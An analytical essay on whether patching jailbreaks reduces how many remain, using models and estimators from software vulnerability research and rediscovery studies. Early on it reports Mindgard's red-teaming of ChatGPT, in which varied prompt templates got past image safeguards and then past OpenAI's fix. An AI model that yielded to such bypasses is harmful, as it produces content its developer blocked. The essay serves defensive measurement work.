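# Does fixing discovered jailbreaks leave fewer to find?

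## What would it mean for fixes to use up the supply of jailbreaks?

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer has built safeguards to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. Outsiders look for jailbreaks, and developers block the ones they learn about. Each fix may leave fewer jailbreaks to find, in which case the model gets safer over time. Or the developer may only be keeping pace, with attackers finding a new jailbreak for every one it blocks.

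A case from June 2026 fits either description. Mindgard, a British company that looks for ways round the safeguards of AI models, found that small changes to a widely known prompt template got ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images. OpenAI added safeguards against prompts of that type. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), Mindgard's researchers then said they had found other ways past the new restrictions. There may have been only a handful of ways past the safeguards, and the researchers had moved on to the next, or there may have been thousands, so that the fix made no difference to how long the next search took. One bypass cannot show which is true, and a dozen could do so only if somebody recorded how much work each one took.

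People who secure ordinary software have argued for much longer about the same problem with vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier describes a vulnerability as a programming mistake that lets an adversary into a system (*Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, 2014). The computer scientist Jonathan Spring defines one more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten (*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, 2023). Jailbreaks fit the broader definition, since a developer's rules about what its model may produce are a policy of this sort. Spring points out that policies differ between organisations and change over time, so the number of flaws in a system depends partly on what its owner has decided to forbid. The same difficulty applies to counting jailbreaks.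 OpenAI's rules against extreme violence, for instance, make exceptions for some educational, historical, artistic and news contexts.

A patch is any change meant to stop a known flaw. In software it is usually corrected code, and it protects only the users who install it. Many companies run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A language model has no faulty line of code to correct, so developers patch it in two main ways. They can train the model further on examples of the jailbreak paired with refusals, until it refuses that input and, they hope, others like it. Or they can leave the model unchanged and train a new safety classifier, or retrain an old one, on the jailbreak. Safety classifiers are separate and usually smaller models that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones.

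### How long an attacker has to wait

People usually justify hunting for flaws by arguing that once defenders find and fix a flaw, attackers can no longer find it. Eric Rescorla set out to test this claim in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004). How much a fix helps depends on how many flaws there were to begin with, as a very simple model shows.

Call all the flaws present in a system at a given time, found or not, its pool. Suppose the pool holds N flaws, and that an attacker who is searching finds any particular one of them at a rate r per hour. The chance that a given flaw is still unfound after t hours is e^(−rt). The chance that all N are still unfound is that number multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−rNt), and from this it follows that the expected wait for the first find is

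1/(rN).

If the defenders fix k of the flaws, the wait grows to 1/(r(N − k)). Software engineers call this the Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the earliest models of how programs become more reliable as their defects are fixed. Its central assumption, as Tian (2023) states in *Software Reliability and Safety*, is that the failure rate is proportional to the number of defects remaining, so each repair lowers it by the same amount.

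Suppose one system has 50 flaws, and an attacker needs an average of 10,000 hours to find any particular one. The expected time to find the first flaw is 10,000/50, or 200 hours. A second system has 1,000,000 flaws, each of which takes an average of 200 million hours to find. The expected time to find its first flaw is also 200 hours, so an attacker trying both systems for the first time will find them equally hard to break.

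Each developer then fixes 25 flaws. In the system with 50, the attacker's wait doubles from 200 hours to 400. In the system with a million, it grows by 18 seconds, which is too little to measure. That developer would have to fix 500,000 flaws to double the wait.

So testing how hard a system is to break today does not show how much patching will improve it. A model that resists skilled attackers for weeks may have a few jailbreaks that are each fairly easy to find, or an enormous number that are each very hard to find. Fixing the jailbreaks people report will help much only in the first case.

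In the formula, the wait for the next find depends on the share of the pool that defenders remove. Fixing a tenth of the pool lengthens the wait by about 11%, fixing half doubles it, and fixing nine-tenths multiplies it by ten. Attackers can cancel these gains by searching harder. If twice as many people attack the model, or the same people get tools that work twice as fast, the developer has to remove half of all the flaws to keep the wait the same.

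Depletion here means a drop, caused by fixing, in the number of flaws in the pool or in the rate at which people can find them. A pool is sparse if a realistic amount of fixing noticeably shrinks it, and dense otherwise. Whether a pool is sparse therefore depends on how much fixing the defenders can do, not only on how many flaws it contains.

### New flaws and unequal flaws

The simple model leaves out two important things. One is that systems change, and new code, a new model version or a faulty fix can add flaws. If this inflow is *a* flaws per year, and the defenders find and fix each existing flaw at a rate of *s* per year, the pool settles at *a/s* flaws. With an inflow of 25 a year and a rate of one half, it settles at 50. The developer then fixes about 25 flaws every year, but the attacker's wait stays at 200 hours. Without those fixes, the pool would grow by 25 a year. Doubling the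 search effort would bring the pool down to 25, but only for as long as the extra effort lasted.

The security engineer Dan Guido (2014), in *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, thought that much real software was in this state. Browser makers competed on the speed of their JavaScript interpreters, which run the code in web pages, and sometimes rewrote them several times a year. Guido thought they probably introduced about as many bugs as they fixed. He gave OpenSSH and qmail as counterexamples, because they have little new code, specifications that rarely change, and few bugs. For all software, Dan Geer (2019), in *Curves of Error*, multiplied 100 billion lines of code by an old rule of thumb of about 40 flaws per thousand lines and got 4 billion new flaws a year. This rough estimate includes flaws that an attacker couldn't use.

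The other omission is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, describes someone testing a program. After ten minutes, the tester may find a bug that appears about every ten minutes, then after half an hour one that appears about every 42 minutes, and so on towards the obscure ones. Defenders therefore tend to remove first the flaws that attackers would have found first, and a fix can be worth far more than its share of the total number of flaws.

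Suppose a system has ten easy flaws, each of which takes an average of 1,000 hours to find, and a million hard ones that take an average of a billion hours each. An attacker will find a first flaw after about 91 hours on average, and ten times out of eleven it will be an easy one. If the developer fixes the ten easy flaws, the average rises to 1,000 hours. Those fixes remove only a thousandth of one per cent of the flaws, but they make the attacker's search eleven times as long. Fixing ten of the hard flaws after that adds only 36 seconds.

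Anyone who watched only the first ten fixes would greatly underestimate how many flaws remain. Each fix lowered the attacker's rate of finding flaws by the same amount, and one more drop of that size would bring the rate to zero, so the equal-step model would estimate that one flaw remains when there are a million. Errors like this may be why the model does badly on real programs. According to *A Bayesian modification to the Jelinski-Moranda software reliability growth model*, its predictions are often grossly inaccurate and tend to be optimistic, probably because it relies on an implausible assumption. The most likely candidate seems to be the assumption that all flaws are equally easy to find.

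Real pools presumably have a range of difficulty rather than two distinct groups. For that case, Anderson derives a rule that after long testing and repair, the rate at which failures turn up falls roughly as K/t, where t is the testing time so far and K is a constant that depends on how good the code was at the start. The wait for the next flaw therefore grows in proportion to t. Under this rule, patching never stops helping, but doubling the wait takes as much testing as has already been done, so a team that has put in 100,000 hours must put in another 100,000. The rule also assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime.

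### Sparse, dense, or both

Schneier popularized this argument in 2014, during a debate over whether American intelligence agencies should report the software vulnerabilities they found or keep them for attacks. He thought the answer depended on how common vulnerabilities are. If they are sparse, every fix improves security and may well deprive a foreign agency of a flaw it had also found. If they are plentiful, the Americans and the Chinese will mostly find different flaws, and fixing the American ones does little to hinder anybody else. Schneier believed that vulnerabilities were plentiful but that some were much easier to find than others, and he concluded that the government should fix almost everything it found. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for two years until two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

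Geer was more hopeful. In his keynote at that year's Black Hat security conference, part of which he reposted in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014), he proposed that the US government buy up the world's supply of vulnerabilities at ten times any competing bid and publish every one so that vendors could fix them. He recognized that the plan depended on the size of the pool. Taking one flaw from six is a real improvement, whereas "Six-thousand-take-away-one has no detectable value." He believed, without giving a count, that vulnerabilities were "scarce enough for this to work". He thought the plan could work even if they were "merely numerous", because the high prices would attract more finders and speed up the removal. In Lawfare's *Reflections on DefCon and Black Hat*, a contributor who had attended the conference feared that vulnerabilities were less rare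 than Geer supposed.

Two years later Robert Graham gave a third answer on the blog of his company, Errata Security. He argued that vulnerabilities are sparse but code is dense. In a single program that many people examine closely, such as the Chrome browser, fixing works and the remaining flaws become hard to find. But the world has so much code, and it changes so fast, that the same work does not noticeably reduce the total number of flaws. His evidence was mostly about prices. Fifteen years earlier Windows vulnerabilities "fell out of trees", he wrote, and by 2016 a hacker could earn a million dollars for one in an iPhone. Prices would be expected to rise this much if the easy flaws had gone, but the rise could also have come from buyers growing richer or more eager. Guido's reply to Geer also suggests that density depends on the particular program and how its developers build it, so the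 question has no single answer for software as a whole.

Spring gives the most pessimistic answer. He argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are "essentially unlimited", based on results in the theory of computing such as Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding what an arbitrary program will do. He would rather see money go into spreading patches quickly and building systems that survive an attack. His argument is a good reason never to announce that the last flaw is gone, but it is much less useful for estimating how long an attacker has to search for the next one. That depends on how easy the remaining flaws are to find, taken together. Even with an unlimited supply, a flaw might be found only once in ten years if nearly all of them are very hard to find, so Spring and Graham could both be right about Chrome.

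### What one would have to measure

To apply this to AI models, one would first want to know the size of the pool. Nobody can count flaws that nobody has found, though statisticians have ways of estimating their number. It is also unclear what to count. Changing one word of a jailbreak strictly makes a new variant, so the number of variants, meaning exact jailbreaks, could be astronomical, while the number of mechanisms, meaning the underlying weaknesses that many variants exploit, might be small. Software has a milder form of the same problem. Anderson points out in *Why Information Security is Hard* that if half of a system's security-critical bugs are stack overflows (a common kind of memory error), a new compiler might remove all of those bugs. Models may also have larger pools than programs because they accept almost any text as input.

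The rate at which new flaws appear has to be measured separately, because a record of fixes alone is ambiguous. Geer (2015) suggested in *The Undiscovered* that a constant stream of patches might mean that a program's flaws are too dense to diminish. But a small pool of flaws would produce the same stream if new flaws appeared as fast as old ones were fixed. For a model, more patching is close to pointless if the pool is dense, whereas if the pool is small and keeps refilling, the developer should look at which flaws each new version introduces. Prices might help distinguish the two cases. Guido proposed using a bug bounty as a gauge: a company that can buy flaws for $500 each and patches more than ten a month probably has a dense pool, and if it then rebuilds the software properly, the price should rise and the number of reports should fall.

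The remaining factor is the overlap between what defenders find and what attackers find. Anderson illustrates it with a product that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. Paddy, the attacker, can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds one bug. Brian, the defender, can test for 10 million hours a year. At those rates, Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is about 1%, so Paddy almost certainly still gets in even though Brian tests for ten thousand times as long. Anderson's own figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, but Brian would need ten times the hours to reach them.

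The example assumes that the two search independently and that every bug is equally hard to find. Real searches may overlap more than this, which helps Brian, or less, which makes Brian's chances even worse than 1%. Heartbleed suggests that people working separately are sometimes drawn to the same flaw at about the same time. The more often this happens, the more each fix takes away from attackers. But Anderson also notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, and then a second tester with different habits can quickly find several bugs. The same could hold for red-teamers, who attack a model with its owner's consent to find its flaws. Where they and the attackers both start from well-known prompt templates, as Mindgard did, they may keep finding the same jailbreaks. An attacker with an unfamiliar method could find the model about as easy to jailbreak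 as it was before the red-teamers began.

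## How can one estimate the flaws nobody has found?

When two teams search the same system separately, the overlap between their lists roughly indicates how many flaws both have missed. If they mostly find the same flaws, probably few others of similar difficulty remain, but if they rarely do, a great many probably remain. Biologists count animals this way, and software engineers had borrowed the method by 1993. Other methods use repeated reports, the dates of discoveries, or searches that found nothing.

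### Two lists and their overlap

To estimate the number of frogs in a pond, a biologist catches a batch, marks them and lets them go, then later catches another batch and counts the marks. If a tenth of the later batch have marks, the marked frogs are probably about a tenth of the pond. This method is capture-recapture. With flaws, the lists of two teams take the place of the two catches. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear on both lists, then m/n₂ should be close to n₁/N, where N is the total. So

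N ≈ n₁n₂/m.

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found an eighth of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about an eighth of all the flaws, which makes the total, N, about 800. Together the teams have found 170 different flaws, which leaves about 630 still to find.

Geer recommends a slightly different formula, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, which gives 743. Both estimates depend heavily on the overlap, which is small and partly due to luck. If 5 flaws had matched, the simple formula would have given 1,600, and if 15 had matched, 533.

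The method also assumes that the pond stays the same between catches and that every frog is equally easy to catch. Some flaws are easier to find than others, which can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the program really has 6,000 flaws, of which 16 are easy to find. Each team finds 12 of the easy ones, and if the teams work independently, about 9 of those will be on both lists (12 × 12/16). The first team also finds 88 of the 5,984 hard flaws and the second finds 68, with about one in common. The totals are again 100, 80 and 10, so the formula again gives 800. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so it contains very little information about the hard ones.

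Geer describes a partial remedy from a 1993 paper by Scott Vander Wiel and Lawrence Votta, who simulated design reviews of software projects. They suggested sorting flaws into groups of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. In the invented case this gives the right answer, 16 easy flaws and 5,984 hard ones, but the estimate for hard flaws depends on a single shared flaw. Two shared hard flaws would have halved that estimate, and with none there would be no estimate.

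The estimate also depends on what the searchers know. If one team knows about memory errors and the other about passwords, they will find few of the same flaws even if there are few to find, and the estimate will be too high. If both teams start from the same public material, they will find many of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Underestimates are probably more common with jailbreaks, since so many people begin with techniques they have read about.

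### Flaws reported once and flaws reported twice

With more than two searchers, one can count how often each flaw turns up. Suppose a developer receives 200 reports of 120 distinct flaws: 90 flaws reported once, 20 reported twice, and 10 reported seven times each. (These figures are invented too.) The Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, puts the chance that the next report describes a new flaw at

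f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of flaws reported exactly once and n is the number of reports. Here it is 90/200, or 45%. To see why, take away one of the 200 reports at random. In 90 cases out of 200, its flaw vanishes from the record, so that report would have been news to somebody who had only the other 199.

A related estimator, Chao1, gives the total number of flaws. It adds to the number already seen, S, a term that also uses f₂, the number of flaws reported exactly twice:

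S + f₁²/(2f₂).

The estimated total is 120 + 90²/(2 × 20), or about 322 flaws, so roughly 200 have not been found. If most of the known flaws had been found several times, the second term would be small.

Neither estimator requires flaws to be equally easy to find. But *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) notes that Chao1 gives only a lower bound on the total. If the system also had a million flaws, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in any given report, the 200 reports would most likely be the same, and the estimate would still be 322.

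In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software testing from ecology, where researchers use them to estimate how many species live in a forest. His main hypothesis was that the rare things a search has found contain almost all the available information about what it has missed. He tried this on AFL, a fuzzer, which runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs. The "species" were mostly different paths through the program's code.

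Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had followed 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the chance was below 1 in a million, and finding a new path took about 15 minutes. No input had crashed the program, and a crash would have counted as something new, so the same figure was an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one.

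The estimates of the total were much less steady. Böhme's counts imply a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24, and AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate was therefore too low, although by the method's estimate AFL had already found 98% of the paths at that point. One likely reason is that AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that took new paths, so its inputs are not independent random draws. This can also cause sudden jumps in coverage. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

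Böhme also points out that all these results apply only to inputs AFL can generate. Estimates from one red team's reports would likewise cover only the jailbreaks that team can find with its methods, and attackers may use other methods.

Spring believes the supply of vulnerabilities is unlimited, so he doesn't think "how many remain?" is a well-formed question. This is a reasonable objection to Chao1, but it applies less to Good-Turing, which estimates how often a search will turn up something new. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) prove that the chance of a new find falls towards zero with enough random testing, even when a system can fail in infinitely many ways, provided that one could in principle put its possible outputs in a numbered list.

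Real reports don't closely resemble random draws, though. If a developer fixes each flaw the day after the first report, nearly every flaw will be reported only once, and the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is new will be near 100%, however small the pool is. Copying lowers the estimate instead, because 500 people may report a jailbreak they all saw on social media, even though it was discovered only once.

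### Fitting a curve to the dates

Reliability growth models don't need repeated reports. They use only the dates on which people found each flaw. An engineer plots the running total against time, fits a curve and checks whether it flattens. The Jelinski–Moranda model gives one such curve. In a close relative, the Goel–Okumoto model, the expected number of flaws found by time t is

a(1 − e^(−bt)),

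where a is the number of flaws at the start and b is the rate at which searchers find each one.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that searchers find 100 flaws in the first year, 60 in the second and 36 in the third. Each year's count is 60% of the previous year's. If that continues, the total will approach 250. Searchers have found 196, so 54 remain. Biologists who remove the animals they catch can estimate the original population from just two hunts, a method Geer calls removal-capture. If two equal hunts catch n₁ and then n₂ animals, there were about n₁²/(n₁ − n₂) at the start. The first two years of flaw counts give 100²/40, which is also 250.

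Other curves may fit nearly as well and imply a very different total. Under Anderson's K/t rule, if people had already tested the program for about 13 months before the record began, 100 finds in the first year and 60 in the second would lead to about 43 in the third. The Goel–Okumoto model gives 36, and chance alone could easily account for the difference. Yet the Goel–Okumoto total stops at 250, while the total under Anderson's rule grows without limit. Andy Ozment fitted several models to the OpenBSD operating system in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) and gave a similar warning about his own results.

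According to Ozment, these models require that the software change little except for repairs and that testing conditions match those of real use. The second requirement is hard to meet in security, because attackers deliberately supply abnormal inputs. The models also require a measure of time that reflects effort, such as hours of testing or calendar years adjusted for the number of people searching.

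This last requirement is hard to meet with public records. An inexhaustible pool would also yield finds of 100, 60 and 36 if the amount of searching fell by 40% each year, and an increase in searching can hide depletion. Ozment notes that only some of a program's users have the skill to find vulnerabilities, and that their share can vary between programs, so sales figures or user numbers are a poor substitute for hours spent searching.

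Search methods also improve. A new technique can sharply increase the number of flaws found in a program that had seemed nearly clean. A flattened curve shows that current methods are running out of flaws to find, but it is little evidence of how many next year's methods will find.

Ozment found that discovery dates in ICAT, the vulnerability database Rescorla had used, could be off by several months. Some vendors also work on a flaw for months or even years before making it public. The last part of the curve is then missing flaws that people have already found, so it flattens even if discovery hasn't slowed.

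A related mistake can make the rate of discovery appear to fall when it is constant. Suppose a developer releases one version of a program a year for five years, and searchers find exactly 10 flaws a year in every version. At the end of the fifth year, a researcher sorts the finds by the age of the version at the time. There are 50 from versions in their first year, 40 from versions in their second, then 30, 20 and 10. The counts fall because fewer versions have reached the later ages, but the researcher could conclude that versions run out of flaws as they age. Dividing each count by the number of versions that reached that age corrects the mistake and gives 10 every time. Records of jailbreaks need the same correction, since developers replace their models often and nobody has had long to attack the newest ones.

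### When the search finds nothing

If each trial has a chance p of success, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who draws 300 jailbreak attempts at random and sees them all fail can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact number of attempts needed for a 1% bound as 299.

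A low limit on the rate of working jailbreaks still allows a large number of them. If the tester drew from a pool of 100 million possible combinations of techniques, a 1% rate would mean a million working jailbreaks. The rule also becomes less useful as the danger gets rarer. Kaur calculates that even if a model refused all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common set of harmful test prompts, this would hardly help to decide whether its true rate of harmful answers was one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. The odds in favour of the higher rate would fall by only 23%.

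The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of a single idea are closer to one trial than to 300, and a skilled attacker doesn't choose attempts at random. Kaur stresses that the success rate depends on the method of attack as well as the model. This can help the tester. Suppose, for illustration, that a red team would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers would be that its rate of harmful answers is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. Measuring the real percentages for a given team would require testing it on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

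### What jailbreak data would have to record

Estimating the size of a pool of flaws requires a system that doesn't change during the search. For a language model, both the model version and its safety classifiers must stay the same. A developer may change either on a public service without announcing it, and each fix prevents the repeat discoveries that capture-recapture and Good-Turing depend on. The developer could avoid both problems by keeping a frozen copy for testers while patching the public one. In 2015, Geer suggested something similar for software, which was to hire three or more independent teams to attack the same target and compare their lists. He knew of nobody who had yet used these methods to estimate undiscovered vulnerabilities.

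The estimate also requires a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same. If every change of wording counts as a new jailbreak, two teams may find none in common, and the estimated pool is infinite. Biologists who identify animals by their DNA face a milder version of this problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that an error in reading the DNA creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again, which makes the population estimate too high. Li and colleagues simulated the extreme case, in which 5% of a system's sessions fail and no two failures count as the same. The chance of meeting a new failure then stays at 5% however long testing continues. A very loose rule, such as treating all role-play as one jailbreak, makes the pool look tiny.

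Li and colleagues mention counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not stop it, a rule that would suit jailbreaks well. Two jailbreaks would count as the same if one patch stopped both, but the developer would have to build the patch to find out.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) use a rule that takes less work and allows for degrees of similarity. They build jailbreaks from primitives, or reusable techniques. For each pair of jailbreaks, they divide the number of primitives the two share by the number of different primitives used across both. If ten equally effective jailbreaks each overlap by half with every other, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, distinct jailbreaks. They use this figure to estimate what a jailbreak costs to find, and the rule of three to set a minimum cost for models on which their search found nothing. They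 don't estimate how many jailbreaks exist.

The third thing to record is effort, including effort that found nothing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), which discusses the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, asks for reports to include the number of runs, the cost of failed ones, the time to the first useful find and the number of duplicates. A list of confirmed flaws has none of these. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) records effort for jailbreaks of AI agents. It counts how many attack strategies testers try on each harmful goal before one works, up to a fixed limit, and uses methods from survival analysis to account for the goals where no strategy worked.

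No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture, Good-Turing or Chao1 to a collection of jailbreaks, though some studies come close. *CoFiBreak* (2026) uses another technique from ecology to compare automated attacks by how many distinct strategies each uses in the same number of successes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful answer, and uses the most dangerous queries to forecast what will happen over a far larger number of queries.

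The closest work is by Li and colleagues, who developed a version of the Good-Turing approach that stays valid when a developer checks the result after every test and stops once it looks good enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, using 538 categories of failure that an AI judge had helped sort. At the start, about 15% of sessions contained a failure of a kind not yet seen. It took 3,045 sessions on average to establish with 95% confidence that this share had fallen below 10%. However, the sessions came from ordinary users doing ordinary tasks, and an attacker would look for the failures those users rarely encounter. The method also weights trivial and catastrophic failures equally.

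A simpler test would be to measure how fast the list of known kinds of failure grows. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, for language models in a given field of use, the list grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, so each tenfold increase in failures would add the same number of new kinds. The paper acknowledges that the measurement needed to check this is missing. It would require counting the distinct kinds of failure in larger and larger samples from one deployed system. A developer with a few thousand jailbreak reports against a single model version could do the same count on those reports.

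## How often do independent searchers find the same software flaw?

Capture-recapture relies on the overlap between searchers' findings, which also shows how likely a fix is to take a flaw away from an attacker. Rescorla argued in 2004 that this hardly ever happens, because two people so rarely find the same flaw that one can ignore the possibility. He also argued that a patch reveals the flaw to attackers while many users are slow to install it, so hunting for flaws may do more harm than good.

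These two uses of overlap need different fractions. Suppose a developer fixes 1,000 flaws, an attacker holds 20, and 10 are on both lists. Those 10 are only 1% of the developer's fixes but half of the attacker's stock. Most studies measure the share of reported flaws that a second person also reported, which corresponds to the 1%. A study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, instead measured the share of a secret stock that other people had also found, which corresponds to the half.

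### Counting duplicate reports

Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption by going through the security bulletins Microsoft published from 2002 to 2004. They covered 288 flaws and credited a finder for 182. In 14 cases, or 7.7% of the 182, two or three people had found the flaw independently. Microsoft also credits people who work together, so Ozment counted a pair only if at least one of the two had said, in public or by email, that the finds were separate. Three people reported one of the flaws to Microsoft, on 6 May, 20 June and 7 July 2004, and Microsoft released the patch on 13 July.

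The fourteen cases show that rediscovery happens, but 7.7% is probably too low an estimate of how often. Microsoft may not have credited every finder. People also have little reason to report a flaw again once a patch is out, so the count covers only the weeks or months that Microsoft spent preparing the patch.

For *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected a much larger set of records from four open-source programs. They counted the flaws that developers had rated high or critical (and medium, for OpenSSL) and that at least two different parties had reported.

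| Program | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are the revised figures, from October 2017. In the July version, Herr and colleagues estimated the rate at 15% to 20% within a year, using more than 4,300 flaws. For Chrome, they relied on the "duplicate" label in the public bug tracker of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. But many of those duplicates came from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, which can file several reports of one flaw, and others came from a single person reporting the same flaw twice.

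For the revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, kept only those from different parties, and limited the Chrome sample to flaws in the stable release, the version most people use. The Chrome and Firefox rates each fell by about three percentage points. They still counted flaws that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found, which seems right, since an attacker can run a fuzzer too. They also dropped a calculation in the July version that suggested the US National Security Agency (NSA) might have already found and kept secret up to a third of the previously unknown flaws discovered in attacks each year.

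In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries made within a year of the first report came in the first month. A second party had reported 6.9% of the Chrome flaws within a month and 10.2% within a year. For Android, the figures were 13.9% and 21.9%. Patching partly explains why most duplicates came early, because people have little reason to report a flaw once it has been patched.

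### A private stock of exploits

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart examined a private group's records of 207 exploits (pieces of code that use a flaw to attack a system). The group, which they call BUSBY, had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016, mostly from flaws its own researchers had found. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public. In the median year, outsiders found 5.76% of the flaws the group held, and in the median 90-day period they found 0.87%. Over the whole 14 years, they found 40%.

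The gap between RAND's results and the public records is widest over short periods. After three months, Herr and colleagues found rediscovery rates of 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, about 11 and 23 times the RAND figure.

However, the yearly figure of 5.76% is much lower than another of RAND's results implies. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before an outsider reveals its flaw. At a steady rate, about 13% of exploits would be lost each year. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, which implies an early loss of about 17% a year. The two calculations used different exploits, which probably explains part of the gap. The estimate of lifetimes left out 80 of the 207, including those for software that is no longer maintained and those that stopped working when developers rewrote the code for other reasons. The 5.76% is also a median, so it doesn't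 reflect how high the rate was in the worst years, and the yearly rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. A loss of 13% a year would be close to the overall rate for the public records, so the two studies' results may be closer than their headline numbers.

Nobody outside RAND and BUSBY can check any of this, because the data are secret. The security writer Hanno Böck wrote on the blog hboeck that the data were so weak that the conclusions were almost meaningless. BUSBY's business is keeping flaws secret, so it had an interest in a low rediscovery rate, and Böck complained that the report never discusses this conflict. BUSBY also withheld another 20 to 30 exploits because they bore on current operations. Their flaws were presumably still secret, so including them would probably have lowered the rate further.

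I think the more damaging objection is that RAND measured the wrong overlap.

Ablon and Bogart wanted to know how often a government and its adversaries find the same flaws. They had no data from adversaries, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in, which they conceded was a "weak assumption". Their estimate could therefore be too high or too low. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, thought it might exaggerate the risk, because rival intelligence agencies have different needs and may search in very different places. But Ablon and Bogart suggested that private groups look for different flaws from public researchers and use different techniques. If adversaries work more like BUSBY than like the public, their overlap with BUSBY would be higher than 5.76%.

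Risk Based Security objected, in a critique on Flashpoint's website, that RAND knew when BUSBY had found each flaw but probably not when the second finder had, only when the flaw became public. To show how much the choice of data matters, the company built its own dataset from Microsoft's credits to researchers and found one flaw that nine different researchers had discovered.

There is very little direct evidence about secret stocks of flaws. When a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools, the leak included five serious flaws, one of which somebody else had used in attacks before the software's developer patched it. Herr and colleagues point out that this would make a rediscovery rate of 20%, but that nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the five were.

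### Why the rates differ so much

Estimates of the rediscovery rate differ between studies, even for a single browser. Herr and colleagues found a rate of 10.8% for Chrome and cite an earlier estimate of 4.6%. A later study found 8.6% for flaws in Chromium's stable releases.

Poor records account for some of the differences. OpenSSL's rate of 3.5% is based on two duplicates, and its records credit only one of the two parties that found Heartbleed, so the best-known rediscovery in software security is missing from the data. Someone connected with the project told Herr and colleagues that open-source developers may patch a flaw in as little as seven days, which leaves little time for a second report. Companies often leave out flaws that their own staff found first. Google's team had independently found one of the Chrome flaws in the sample, but this was recorded only in a comment on someone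 else's report.

The rate of rediscovery also depends on the kind of flaw. BUSBY wanted flaws that it could turn into working attacks, while public programmes receive many shallow ones. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that it received second reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades. However, severity is not a reliable guide to difficulty, because higher bounties for severe flaws draw more people to look for them.

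Searchers who use the same tools also tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues count these cases as rediscovery because attackers can get the tools too. This is reasonable for judging whether a fix hinders an attacker, but misleading for estimating the total number of flaws, because shared tools make that number look smaller than it is.

### Rediscovery as a measure of difficulty

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam et al., 2023) uses rediscovery to measure how hard flaws are to find. It draws on 25,358 reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, covering roughly a decade or more of each, and compares stable releases with development versions used mainly by testers.

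Atefi and colleagues concluded that testers remove many of the easy flaws before a version reaches the public. In Chromium, a second person found 8.6% of the flaws in stable releases and 4.3% of those in development versions. But more outsiders had reported flaws in stable releases (1,297 against 198), and the average flaw stayed open longer there (81 days against 12). Dividing each rate by the number of reporters and the number of days gives a figure about 21 times higher for the development flaws. In Firefox, where the rates were 9.3% for stable releases and 12.4% for development versions, the same division gives a figure only 1.4 times higher for development. This adjustment is crude, partly because it ignores the companies' own staff and automated tools, but it supports the conclusion.

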